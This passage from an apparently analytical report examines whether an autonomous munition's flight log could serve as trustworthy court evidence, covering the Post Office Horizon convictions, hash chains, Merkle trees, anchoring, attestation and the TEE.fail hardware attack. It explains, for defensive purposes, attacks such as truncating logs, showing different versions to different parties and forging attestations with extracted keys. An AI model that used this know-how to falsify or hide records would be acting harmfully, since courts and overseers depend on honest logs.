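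The conversion fault arose after the data had left the phone companies, so the evidence in court would have been incomplete even if every reason for trusting the companies' records was sound. A court that presumes call data reliable therefore needs to specify whether it means the original records or the converted copy. The tables in Ayyash had been converted, as any readable copy of a weapon's log would be.

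The Danish errors also weaken the argument that companies keep accurate records out of self-interest. A spokesman for the country's telephone industry pointed out that companies create this data to run a phone service, not to track people. A company has an interest in getting right the parts of a record that it uses, but a court may need other parts. If a company bills the wrong customer, it will soon hear about it. If it lists a mast in the wrong place, its bills may still be correct and the error may go unnoticed for years.

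From 1999, the British Post Office ran its branches on Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed that money was missing, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the prosecutions. In December 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more.

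English law had made these convictions easier. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered it impractical. Courts could then rely on an older presumption that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary. A sub-postmaster could try to produce such evidence, but the error logs belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office, and many sub-postmasters have said that the helpline told them nobody else was having problems.

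From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It proposed to focus on evidence generated by software and to leave out everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs. By the end of that year, the government had not changed the law. The ministry's distinction would divide a weapon's records, since the munition's video looks like everyday material and "truck, 0.91" is clearly generated by software.

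Horizon's records would have met most of the conditions that the ICC judges listed for call data. Software produced them automatically in the ordinary course of business, specialists oversaw the system, and the Post Office had a commercial interest in accurate accounts. But once the Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of people using Horizon's records, admitting that the system was faulty would have put those convictions in doubt, and its interest in defending the system came to outweigh its interest in accurate records.

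The requirement to show specific irregularities would have done little to help the sub-postmasters. Each of them saw one unexplained shortfall in one branch, which looks like a mistake or a theft. Only someone who could compare branches could see the pattern, and the organisations able to do that were defending the system. The ICC judges may well have been right to find that the errors in Ngaïssona's emails did not amount to a pattern, but the same test is hard to pass for anyone who sees only a small part of the data.

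### Does the reasoning carry over to a weapon's log?

Some of the reasoning for trusting phone companies' records also applies to a munition's log. The munition writes the log automatically, before anyone knows there will be a trial. Armies need accurate logs to find faults and improve their weapons, just as phone companies need accurate bills. It seems reasonable to presume that the munition recorded the time and position its instruments gave, at least until someone shows a fault.

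The presumption is less suited to the detection layer, because the software can be wrong on every flight without any part of the system breaking down. A detection describes something outside the munition, whereas a call record describes an event that the telephone network itself caused, inside the network.

The more serious difficulty is that the army in the minibus case holds the log and has a stake in what it shows. The ICC judges counted the phone network's self-interest as a reason to trust call data, but a phone company ordinarily has no stake in whether a militia leader goes to prison. An army also has an interest in accurate logs, though once a log might incriminate its own people, it may have a stronger interest in altering it. Its self-interest is then a reason to doubt the log.

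The US Supreme Court considered a version of this problem in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). A train had hit a car at a level crossing, and the railway wanted to use a statement that the train's driver had given two days later. The railway argued that the statement was a business record because it routinely took such statements after accidents. The Court disagreed because the statement was mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains. Otherwise, a company could get self-serving accounts treated as reliable evidence by producing them regularly.

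Under this reasoning, the log in the minibus case differs from the paperwork around it. The munition produced its raw records for use in flight and by engineers. The summary that an army lawyer's office prepares a week later, with selected entries and an explanation of each, is much more like the train driver's statement. The ICC judges did say that records companies had produced for litigation were no less authentic than the others. That view is defensible when an outside company runs a standard query on its database, but extending it to an extract the suspect prepared would be a mistake.

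Corrected records raise the same issue. In an English appeal that Brown described to the ICC, a network operator had supplied call data with an obvious error, then a second set without it. A defence expert claimed this showed that someone had manipulated the data, but the court rejected the appeal. A replacement file from a phone company most likely means that somebody fixed a mistake. But if the army supplied a minibus log showing approval after the dive had begun, then a "corrected" version showing it six seconds before impact, a court would need both files and a full account of the changes.

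A motive to tamper with a log is not evidence of tampering, so it does not justify excluding the log, but it can be a reason not to presume the log reliable. The judges in Yekatom and Ngaïssona dismissed unsupported claims that someone had altered the Facebook material as speculation, and a court that treated every military record as suspect would lose a lot of good evidence. The presumption of reliability spares the party relying on a record from having to prove that it is sound, which makes sense when there is little reason to doubt it. Without the presumption, the log could still go into evidence, but the party relying on it would have to explain how it got from the munition to the court.

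How much a court can trust a log also depends on whom it hurts. If the log shows that a commander ordered the strike after a warning, the army's interest in hiding this is a reason to believe it, since few organisations forge evidence against themselves. But judges would have to ask whose interests the log serves. A log that puts all the blame on a junior operator is bad for the army in one sense but may be very convenient for the commander.

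A fairer rule would apply the presumption only after the record's keeper had disclosed the information needed to test it. In 2021, the barrister Paul Marshall and several colleagues proposed something similar for English courts. A party relying on computer evidence would first disclose what it knew about the system's faults and how it managed them. In the minibus case, the army would hand over the complete raw log, the known faults of that software version and a list of everyone who had been able to change the file. The other side would then have some chance of finding specific irregularities. If the army refused, the judges could give the log little weight wherever it favoured the army.

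The army might offer the ground station's log to corroborate the munition's log. That would help expose an accidental fault in one of them, but not a deliberate change to both, because the army keeps both. If the radio link ran through a commercial satellite company, the company's traffic records would be stronger evidence. They would be ordinary business records, which fit the ICC's presumption well, and the company would probably have no stake in the case. They might show that a message left the ground station six seconds before impact, but not whether it was an approval or an order to abort.

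## How can a log be built so that later changes show?

An army that keeps its own log can delete it. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, pointed out that cryptography cannot prevent this. Prevention requires hardware that allows writing but not erasing, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout. Cryptography can only make a log tamper-evident, which means that a checker can detect whether someone has altered, deleted or reordered its entries. Each design for such a log repairs a weakness in a simpler one, so the designs are easiest to follow in order of complexity.

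### A hash of the finished file

The simplest method is to hash the whole file when the flight ends and give the hash to a court. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, whatever the length of the file.

A match does not rule out edits made before the army computed the hash. A mismatch could mean that somebody rewrote the approval, or only that a faulty memory card garbled one temperature reading. A munition that detonates on impact may explode before it can hash a finished file.

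### Hash chains

A hash chain solves the last two problems by hashing the log as it grows. For each new record, the munition joins the record to the previous hash and hashes the result:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Each hash therefore depends on every record up to that point and on their order. If someone changes only record 59,400, its stored hash no longer matches the record, and a checker can see that the mismatch starts there.

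But the formula contains no secret, so anyone who holds the whole chain can change record 59,400, recompute its hash and the 600 that follow, and save the result. A laptop can compute these 601 hashes in well under a second, and the new chain will pass every check. The patent *Event auditing system* describes the same weakness in chained files, where an attacker who alters one file must also alter the linked files, which makes the attack more laborious but does not rule it out. A plain chain protects against someone who can reach the records but not the hashes, but the army can reach both.

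### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey's repair was to add a secret that keeps changing. Before the flight, the munition and a trusted machine somewhere else agree on a secret key, k₁. The munition then does three things for each record:

1. It computes the chain hash hᵢ, as before.
2. It computes a tag, tᵢ = MAC(kᵢ, hᵢ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that only someone with the key can produce.
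3. It hashes the key to get the next one, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and permanently erases kᵢ.

A hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If the munition fails to explode and enemy soldiers recover it after record 30,000, they can use key number 30,001 from its memory to work out every later key, but none of the earlier ones. If they rewrite record 29,000, they can recompute the chain but not the tags. This protection of earlier records is called forward security. The trusted machine still has k₁, so it can regenerate all the keys and check all the tags.

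Schneier and Kelsey also encrypt each record with a key derived from the current key, so the soldiers could not read the earlier records either. An army might want this anyway, since munitions sometimes land intact in enemy territory.

The scheme cannot protect anything written after the attacker takes control, because the machine then writes whatever the attacker wants. Kelsey later added the caveat, reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. If the army had rigged the munition's software before launch, the records would be false but the chain would show no sign of tampering.

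A more basic difficulty for a tribunal is who runs the trusted machine. Schneier and Kelsey considered devices whose holder might want to rewrite the log, such as an electronic wallet that occasionally connects to a bank's trusted computers. The wallet's holder does not control those computers, but in the minibus case the army might well run both the logging device and the trusted machine. If its ground station holds k₁, the army can regenerate all 60,000 keys and write a new log with valid tags. An outside body could hold k₁ instead, but that body could then forge the log, and the court would have to trust it not to.

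Anyone can check a digital signature without being able to make one. Logging schemes with shared keys do not allow public checking, but schemes with public keys take much more computation for both the logger and the verifier (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2011). *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) proposes a publicly checkable scheme intended to reduce that computation on devices with limited resources in hostile surroundings. Signatures help only if the army cannot extract the signing key from the munition, which depends on the hardware.

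### Merkle trees

Checking only part of a chain is also awkward. To show that the approval in record 59,400 belongs to a chain ending in a particular hash, the army would have to hand over the 600 records after it or, in a slightly different design, a hash of each. To show the same for the launch settings in record 1, it would have to hand over the other 59,999 records or their hashes. An army that regards most of the log as secret will not want to do this.

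With a Merkle tree, checking part of a log takes little computation. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method with four records. The software hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, and hashes each pair. It then joins the two resulting hashes and hashes them again. The single hash at the top, usually called the root, depends on all four records, so changing any record changes the root.

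To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the army supplies the record and two hashes: the hash of record 4, and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The court hashes record 3, joins the result to the hash of record 4, hashes the pair, joins that result to the other hash, and hashes again. If the final hash equals the root, this inclusion proof shows that record 3 was in the log. Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof, since the tree gains one level. The minibus log has 60,000 records, fewer than 2¹⁶ (65,536), so a proof needs at most 16 hashes, or 512 bytes at 32 bytes each.

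In practice, proofs are larger than the hashes they contain because software adds formatting. In *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026) built trees over 10,000 entries. Their 14-hash proofs averaged 1,006 bytes, although the hashes alone would take up 448.

The saving is much larger for long logs. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach tested a version of the Merkle tree called a history tree on 80 million events from computer system logs. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one randomly chosen event was in the log, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The prototype added and signed 1,750 events a second on a single processor core. Logs built on Merkle trees are now routine on the internet, where the Certificate Transparency system uses them to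 record the certificates that identify websites.

Crosby and Wallach were mainly interested in loggers that nobody trusts, and a tribunal has to deal with the same problem. They wanted a way to check that records had only been added to a log between two dates, and that none had been changed or removed. Suppose the munition reports a root after four records and another after eight. The second root is the hash of two hashes joined together, and the left one is the first root, so the army only needs to supply the right one. The court joins it to the old root, hashes the pair and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four records are the same in both versions. This is called a consistency proof, and other numbers of records can take a few more hashes. In the prototype, these proofs were about 1,200 to 2,500 bytes long, even when the two versions were two million events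 apart.

An inclusion proof would let the army disclose record 59,400 and keep everything else secret, but this also makes selective disclosure easier. The army could prove that the approval was in the log and not disclose an order to abort two seconds later. Crosby and Wallach partly solve this with a tree that can carry labels for the types of event under each branch. The logger can then prove that a list of all events with a given label is complete. A court could ask for every approval and abort order in the flight, and detect a missing one without seeing the video or the flight data. This works only if the munition labelled the records correctly when it wrote them.

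### Replacing the whole log

The army can still write an entirely new log. It can invent 60,000 records, build a consistent tree over them and, if it controls the signing key, sign the root. Every proof will be valid. The replacement can be exposed only if someone outside the army kept something from the original.

Anchoring means lodging a log's hash with an outside party, or witness, which stores the hash and the time it arrived. If the army later produces a different log, its hash will not match the stored one. The witness needs only the 32-byte hash and in practice cannot work back from it to the video or the target's position, so anchoring reveals little secret information.

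*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the logs of AI agents on a public blockchain, and explains why the anchor should be outside the operator's control. Amazon's CloudTrail service supplies hashes that protect its customers' cloud logs, but customers have to trust Amazon as the operator. Such trust is no use when the operator is a party to the dispute. An anchor on another army server would have the same defect in the minibus case. Choosing who should hold it instead is as much a political question as a technical one.

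Timing matters as much as independence. If the army lodges a root a week after the strike, it has had a week to edit the log, and the root protects the log only from that day on. A root that reaches the witness during the flight is far more valuable, because the army probably does not yet know that the vehicle is a minibus and would have to falsify records before learning what it needed to hide.

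### Cutting off the end

The easiest way to attack a hash chain is truncation, the removal of the newest entries. It takes no computation, because if somebody deletes the last 601 of 60,000 records, the remaining 59,399 still form a valid chain. It is also an obvious thing to try, since the records just before impact are the most likely to incriminate somebody.

A hash chain can also lose entries by accident and still pass verification. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested software that decides whether AI agents may carry out particular actions and writes each decision into a hash chain. In one experiment, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then crashed the database. Over five runs, the chains lost seven decisions that the software had already announced, at least one in each run, but every chain still passed verification.

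Schneier and Kelsey's defence against truncation is to have the machine write a special closing entry and erase its key, so a log without that entry is visibly incomplete. This works badly for a munition. One that is shot down never writes the entry, and one that hits its target would have to write it just before the explosion, while events a court would want to know about are still happening. An untampered log could therefore look the same as a truncated one.

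Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, found that an attacker could delete records from the end of Schneier and Kelsey's log before those records reached the trusted machine. They also found that someone who checks the log on the captured device can miss changes to older entries if the trusted machine confirms only the last tag. The trusted machine detects those changes only when it receives the full log and checks every tag.

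Their repair combines the signature on each new record into a single running signature and erases the separate ones. An attacker who deletes the last few records cannot remove their signatures from the combined one, so the truncated log fails the check. The drawback is that if a crash damages one block of the munition's memory, the combined signature can no longer verify any of the records, including the undamaged ones. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), which presents a fast logger called Nitro, still counts truncation as a threat to any system that stores its tags unencrypted next to a readable log.

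Anchoring deals with truncation more simply, provided the witness stores the number of records along with the root, as Yağız and colleagues recommend. If the witness holds a root for 60,000 records and the army produces 59,399, the army has to explain what happened to the other 601. The army could still destroy the entire log, but it could hardly claim that the log never existed.

### Showing different logs to different people

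An army could also show different versions of the log to different parties, which is called a split-view attack. It might give the tribunal a log in which the software steadily labelled the vehicle "truck", so that the operator looks blameless, and give the manufacturer one in which the label kept changing, to support a refund claim. If the army can sign both, neither recipient will find anything wrong with its own copy.

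Recipients can compare the signed roots they receive to detect conflicting versions of the log. In Crosby and Wallach's model, everyone who receives a signed root passes it on to auditors, who exchange roots and demand proofs that the roots are consistent with each other. Alternatively, the logger publishes each root where everybody can see it. Two signed roots for the same flight and the same number of records, but with different values, are proof of cheating that the army cannot easily explain away. The model needs at least one auditor who cannot be corrupted. It also needs auditors to carry out the checks, because the logger can safely tamper with the records under any root that is known to go unchecked.

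A single witness could collude with the army and accept two versions of the log. Several witnesses with different loyalties make this harder, as long as they compare what they have accepted. Schneier and Kelsey suggested that two devices exchange their latest chain hashes and each write the other's into its own log, so that anyone rewriting one log must also rewrite the other. If the munition exchanged hashes with the army's ground station, tampering would be harder for a dishonest operator, but not for the army, which holds both logs. An exchange with an ally's aircraft would be more useful.

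### The minibus flight, summary by summary

Suppose the munition builds a Merkle tree as it flies and, every 10 seconds, sends a witness a signed summary containing the current root and the number of records. It writes 100 records a second, so each summary commits it to another 1,000 records. If the link fails, up to 1,000 records already written are uncommitted, meaning that no outsider holds a hash that covers them.

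The munition sends a summary every 1,000 records, the last at record 59,000. The next is due at record 60,000, the moment the munition explodes, so the final 1,000 records are left uncommitted. The first image of the vehicle reached the operator in that stretch, at record 59,350, and the approval came at record 59,400. The witness could confirm 9 minutes and 50 seconds of circling but nothing about the decision to attack.

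Sending summaries more often narrows the gap. The table uses 965 bytes as the size of a signed summary, which is the minimum in a robot logging system that White and colleagues built.

| Interval between summaries | Summaries in 10 minutes | Total data | Average data rate | Most records left uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 58 kB | 0.8 kbit/s | 1,000 |
| 1 second | 600 | 579 kB | 7.7 kbit/s | 100 |
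| 0.1 seconds | 6,000 | 5.8 MB | 77 kbit/s | 10 |

Even the last row needs far less capacity than a video link. Each summary could also be cut to 100 bytes, with a 4-byte count, a 32-byte root and a 64-byte signature, so sending one every second would take less than 1 kbit/s.

A better approach might be for the munition to send an extra summary whenever its software selected a target or received an approval or an abort order. A summary at record 59,400 would commit the army to both the first image and the approval, and so to the half-second gap between them. The six seconds of the dive would still need frequent summaries, in case the label changed or somebody tried to call off the attack.

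The summaries do not preserve the records. If the munition keeps its log on board and the explosion destroys it, the witness has hashes but no records to compare them with. The army therefore also has to radio the important records to the ground, or protect the memory well enough that it survives the impact.

### What it costs on robots

*Black Block Recorder* (White, Caiazza and colleagues, 2019) presents a working example of anchored logging for robots. It addresses the risk that after an accident, someone with access to a robot, possibly its own maker, could delete or alter the records. The recorder chains each message to the one before and regularly sends a checkpoint to a ledger, a shared database that several organisations keep and check. A checkpoint is 36 bytes (a 32-byte hash and a 4-byte counter), but the message that carries it is at least 965 bytes after the robot and the recorder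 sign it and the software packages it. Nearly all of the traffic is therefore signatures and formatting.

The researchers calculated the checkpoint traffic for a TurtleBot3, a small research robot that produces 20 streams of data and about 1,000 messages a second. Its ordinary log grows by 1.4 megabytes a second. Sending every checkpoint, in batches once a second, would take about 400 kbit/s. Sending one checkpoint per stream per second would take about 110 kbit/s, or roughly 1% of the rate at which the log grows. According to White and colleagues, a change can still be detected when fewer checkpoints are sent, but it is harder to locate. This is true only of records followed by a checkpoint. Changes to records made after the last checkpoint may go undetected, and in a weapon those records matter most.

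They chose a chain over Crosby and Wallach's tree because robots have less computing power to spare than auditors do. Adding an entry to a chain takes the same amount of computation however long the log is, while the amount for a tree rises slowly as the log grows. The difference is small for the minibus log, since a tree over the whole flight takes about 120,000 hashes, or 200 a second. How much the army will disclose is a better reason to choose one or the other. A chain is fine if the army will hand over the full log, but a tree is better if it will release only selected records.

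The recorder can also resume from its last checkpoint after a power cut, whereas some earlier designs commit in advance to a secret key that a power cut could erase. The drawback is that the chain contains no evolving secret, so anyone who takes over the recorder can recompute everything since the last published checkpoint. The system therefore relies heavily on publishing checkpoints often.

*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a logging scheme designed for devices with unreliable connections. The device computes two hashes per entry, one of the entry and one that extends a chain, and erases the old chain value each time. When it has a connection, it sends a trusted notary a batch of entry hashes and their times, along with the latest chain value. The notary recomputes the chain. If somebody broke into the device and altered entries waiting to be sent, the notary's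 result will not match the chain value from the device.

The notary arranges each hour's hashes in a tree ordered by time, then keeps only the root and 16 secretly chosen bits for each of 4,096 slices of the hour. This comes to about 8 kilobytes per device per hour, no matter how many entries there were. If the root later fails to match, the notary can use those bits to find the slice with the change. Someone who alters an entry has a 1 in 65,536 chance of hiding which slice it was in, though the root would still fail to match. A slice covers about a second and holds roughly 100 of the munition's records. The notary could therefore tell that someone had tampered with the log around the time of the approval, but not necessarily whether they had changed the approval or the image before it.

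One 64-core server processed 718,703 entries a second, enough for about 7,000 munitions each writing 100 records a second. Each munition would have to send 3.2 kilobytes of hashes a second, more than periodic summaries require. In return, another device can get a receipt proving that the munition logged a particular exchange with it, and the receipt stays valid even if someone deletes the whole log. An allied drone that had warned the munition about a civilian vehicle could keep such a receipt. The scheme depends on the notary, which Koisser and Sadeghi suggest could be the manufacturer or a regulator.

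### Jamming, destruction and small processors

A weapon is a harder setting than a warehouse robot, mainly because somebody may try to cut its radio link. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) reports that small drones often share unlicensed radio bands with Wi-Fi, and that even a jammer of moderate power can completely break their command and telemetry links. Switching rapidly between frequencies is a common, lightweight defence, but adaptive jammers can follow the pattern. Stronger defences, such as antenna arrays and high-power amplifiers, are generally too big, heavy or power-hungry for a small aircraft.

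A short period of jamming does little harm to the log, because the munition keeps building its tree and the first summary to get through afterwards covers everything since the last one received. But if jamming began after eight minutes and the link never returned, the last 12,000 records of the minibus flight would have no anchor. Evolving keys would still protect those records against an enemy who recovered the wreck, but not against an army that had kept the starting key.

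This gap is a particular problem for autonomous weapons, because one reason to give a munition autonomy is to let it finish an attack when jamming cuts it off from its operator. Strikes in which nobody could have approved the target are therefore among the most likely to end without an anchored record. An army could also switch off the transmissions itself and blame the enemy, since the witness would receive nothing in either case. A third party's measurements of radio interference in the area might show whether there was jamming.

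A stricter rule would forbid the weapon from acting without a record. In Shaw's system, the software saves each decision to disk before announcing it, and returns an error if it cannot. Shaw ran it 70 times with 13 kinds of fault, such as crashes, frozen processes and full disks, and compared 155,946 requests with the chain. Every decision the software had announced was in the chain. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, and a single chain recorded a median of 58.5 decisions a second. That is too slow to save all 100 of the munition's records each second, but fast enough for approvals and target selections.

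If the rule required only a record on board, the explosion could still destroy that record. If it required an acknowledgement from a witness, anyone with a jammer could stop the attack, and few armies would accept that. An approval in the ground station's log would also not prove that the munition received it in time. In Shaw's tests, the chain contained 4,548 decisions that reached the requesting program after its two-second deadline and another 287 that never reached it.

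Small processors are less of an obstacle now than when Ma and Tsudik wrote. They calculated that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme adds at least 64 bytes to every entry, which they considered impractical for sensors and medical implants. It would add 3.84 megabytes to the minibus log, which is very little on a device that stores video. Signatures are the larger burden. Crosby and Wallach's prototype handled 1,750 events a second when it did its own signing and 10,500 when another processor did it. A munition can get most of that speedup by signing only its summaries. With one summary every 10 seconds, the minibus log would need 60 signatures instead of 60,000.

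These estimates are encouraging, but they don't come from weapons. White and colleagues measured their recorder's performance on a laptop-class processor, and Yağız and colleagues used a workstation to test a design meant for small devices. Koisser and Sadeghi timed the notary's server, but they only counted the device's operations and didn't time them. Shaw ran tests on a laptop, and none of the faults in them was a loss of power, which happens whenever a loitering munition hits its target and explodes.

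## How can a court know which device and software wrote the log?

If the minibus log has a valid signature and matches the hashes that a witness stored during the flight, the court knows that nobody has edited it since then, but not that a munition wrote it. A laptop on an army base could have run the same logging software, made up 60,000 records and sent the hashes to the witness on time. Even if a munition wrote the log, it might have been running a different detection program from the one that passed the army's tests.

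Attestation is meant to settle both points. It is signed evidence from a device about its identity and the software it is running.

### From the chip upward

Attestation starts with a secret key inside protected hardware, which can sign with the key but is designed never to release it. The hardware may be a separate chip or an isolated part of the main processor called a trusted execution environment. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the protection in AMD's server processors, describes one arrangement. The factory fuses secrets into each chip, and the chip derives its signing key from them, so two chips running identical firmware have different keys. AMD's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which signs a certificate for each chip's key. Anyone who trusts the root key can follow the certificates down to a single chip.

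The key identifies the chip but not the software. Identifying the software requires measured boot, in which each program hashes the next one before starting it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give a three-stage example in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. A program in read-only memory runs first. It hashes and starts the bootloader, which then hashes and starts the core of the operating system. On a munition, the operating system could then hash the flight software, the detection model and the settings. A program must not be able to alter the hash that an earlier one took of it, because otherwise a doctored bootloader could pass as the genuine one.

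The protected hardware signs all these hashes, and a verifier compares them with a list of known-good values. A mismatch does not prove that a change was malicious, since the change could be a routine update that nobody added to the list.

Nothing measures the first program in the sequence, so somebody has to vouch for it. Birkholz and colleagues call such a component a "root of trust." Measured boot also covers only the software the munition loaded at startup. If an attacker takes over the flight software in mid-air, the startup hashes will still be correct. A designer can at least have the hardware withhold the log-signing key unless the hashes match approved values. A munition that started up with altered software might still fly, but it could not sign its log.

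### Who vouches for what

RFC 9334 divides the work among several roles, and one organisation can fill more than one of them.

| Role | What it does | Who might fill it in the minibus case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The munition |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its key | The chip maker or the army |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the known good hashes | The munition's manufacturer or the army |
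| Verifier | Checks the evidence against those hashes | An army server or the court's expert |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The court |

The verifier also needs to know that the evidence is recent. Many protected environments lack a trusted clock, so the verifier can send an unpredictable number, called a nonce, for the device to sign along with the hashes. The signature must be newer than the nonce. A court cannot send a nonce to a munition that has exploded, so somebody has to send one just before launch or during the flight and keep the signed response.

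Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to verify a device's evidence and deliver the result. In the passport model, the verifier checks the evidence and gives the device a signed result to show to others. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and sends it to a verifier of its choice. The background-check model is better for a tribunal, because a passport from an army server would show only that the army had approved its own munition. With the original evidence, the court's expert could also repeat the check years later.

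A munition may also contain several computers, and each needs to produce its own evidence. Attesting the flight computer would not show what the camera's processor was running. The ground station that sent the approval needs attesting too.

### What a court could re-run

A court can tie a log to a particular model if the log's first record contains hashes of the software build, the model file and the settings. That record should also contain the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers. Some tracking programs use random numbers to test guesses about where an object will move next, and the same seed will produce the same guesses. If an outside witness holds an early summary that covers this record, the army cannot substitute another model after the strike and must either hand over a file that matches the hash or explain why it won't.

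The court's expert could then run the stored video through the model. If the log gives "truck, 0.91" at record 59,350 and the re-run gives "bus, 0.64", something is wrong with the entry, the video or the munition. A match would be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because an army could get matching labels by doctoring the video and then running the genuine model on it.

The expert could also change one setting and run the program again. If a commander had lowered the required confidence score from 0.9 to 0.4, a re-run at 0.9 would show whether the munition would still have selected the minibus. A re-run with the operator's approval removed from the inputs would show whether the software would have triggered the dive anyway. These tests can use the recorded video only up to the point where the flight would have changed, because a munition that kept circling would have filmed something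 else.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that uses this kind of re-run to work out which members of a group of AI agents, robots and people were responsible for an accident. The author of each message signs it and includes hashes of the earlier messages it acts on. In the minibus case, the operator's approval would therefore point to a particular detection, and nobody could later attach the approval to a clearer image. To test whether a message caused the harm, the system removes it, re-runs the events and checks whether the harm becomes less likely.

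When the researchers inserted forged messages into an unsigned copy of the record, the system blamed an innocent party in all 450 trials. With signatures, every forgery failed the check and the verdict did not change. The researchers also simulated 600 incidents in which insiders with valid keys manipulated events so that an innocent party helped cause the harm. The system recorded that party's involvement every time but never found it culpable, because that finding requires a breach of duty in the party's own signed conduct. An operator who approved a strike because a colleague had put false labels on the screen would be in a similar position.

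Running a model twice on the same input can give slightly different outputs, because computers round after each step of a calculation and the order of the steps can change. In ordinary computer arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Such a difference could push a detection across a threshold. Du and Chen got identical outputs only when they fixed the model files and seeds and ran replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. Without those conditions, the expert would have to run the model many times and report how often the result agreed with the log.

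Their evidence comes from language models solving arithmetic problems and from a simulated robot facility, with no physical robots. The system also assumes that nobody steals a signing key, so it attributes anything signed with a key to that key's holder. If the army generates the operator's key and keeps a copy, it can sign an approval that the operator never gave.

The army may also refuse to give outsiders its model or source code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to certify properties of proprietary software without disclosing it. Protected machines build and audit the software, then issue a certificate that others can check. The paper recommends that a neutral third party host those machines, because a developer who hosts them could forge certificates.

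### Signing at the moment of capture

A device can sign sensor data as it captures it. The best-known standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers and software companies. A compatible camera hashes each photograph and signs the hash along with details such as the time and the device. These signed details, called Content Credentials, accompany the image, and editing programs can add signed entries about later changes. Anyone can check the signatures against the signers' certificates. If a munition signed its video this way, an expert could confirm that a particular frame came from its camera, even if the rest of the log was lost.

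An earlier design, *AliDrone* (Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, 2018), applied the idea to a drone's position. It was meant to let a commercial drone prove that it had stayed out of no-fly zones, even if its operator was dishonest. Protected hardware on the drone reads its position from satellite signals and signs each reading with a factory-made key that the operator cannot read. After the flight, the operator gives the signed positions to an auditor.

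The proof depends on the drone's top speed. Suppose it was at one point at time t₁ and at another at time t₂. It can have visited some third place in between only if

d₁ + d₂ ≤ v(t₂ − t₁)

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from that place to the two points, and v is the drone's maximum speed. Say the munition's maximum speed is 50 metres a second and two signed positions are 10 seconds apart, so it can have flown at most 500 metres between them. If the minibus was 400 metres from the first position and 300 from the second, the munition would have needed to fly 700 metres to reach it on the way. The army could then show that another weapon hit the minibus.

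A drone far from any forbidden zone needs few signed positions to prove it stayed out, so AliDrone takes more of them only as it gets close. The researchers tested this by driving the equipment in a car. On a drive away from an airport, 14 signed positions were enough, compared with 649 at a fixed rate of one a second. Among 94 small zones around houses, the system sometimes needed the receiver's maximum of five readings a second, and one missed reading left a gap in the proof. The small computer could not sign five readings a second with 2,048-bit keys, only with 1,024-bit keys, which American standards had already ruled out for new signatures. Other signature schemes are much faster, so the slow signing is a flaw in the prototype more than in the idea.

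Liu and colleagues place the burden of proof on the operator, so the auditor concludes that the drone broke the rules if the recorded positions are insufficient. That may be acceptable for a fine, but a criminal court could not treat a gap in a munition's positions as proof of guilt. The design also depends on a satellite receiver that supplies true positions. An operator could plug in a device that supplies false ones, and the protected hardware would sign them. The researchers suggest building the receiver into that hardware. Even then, the signatures would show only where the signing hardware was, and an operator could remove it and fly it elsewhere on another drone.

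### How these guarantees have failed

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed in *TEE.fail* an attack on the protected processors that many data centres rely on. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines by physically observing the traffic between processor and memory. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000, and they wrote that a hobbyist could build it from second-hand parts. With a stolen key, they could produce valid attestations for software running with no protection. They also broke protections on AMD's processors.

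According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, one forged report contained nonsensical measurement hashes and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. A verifier that compared the hashes with known good values would have caught that report, but a forger can just as easily insert the correct hashes.

Neither company plans to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, repeats that Intel's protection does not cover physical attacks of this type, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot repair existing processors with an update. Some services now also check that the machine is in a secure data centre, which nobody can do for a munition in flight.

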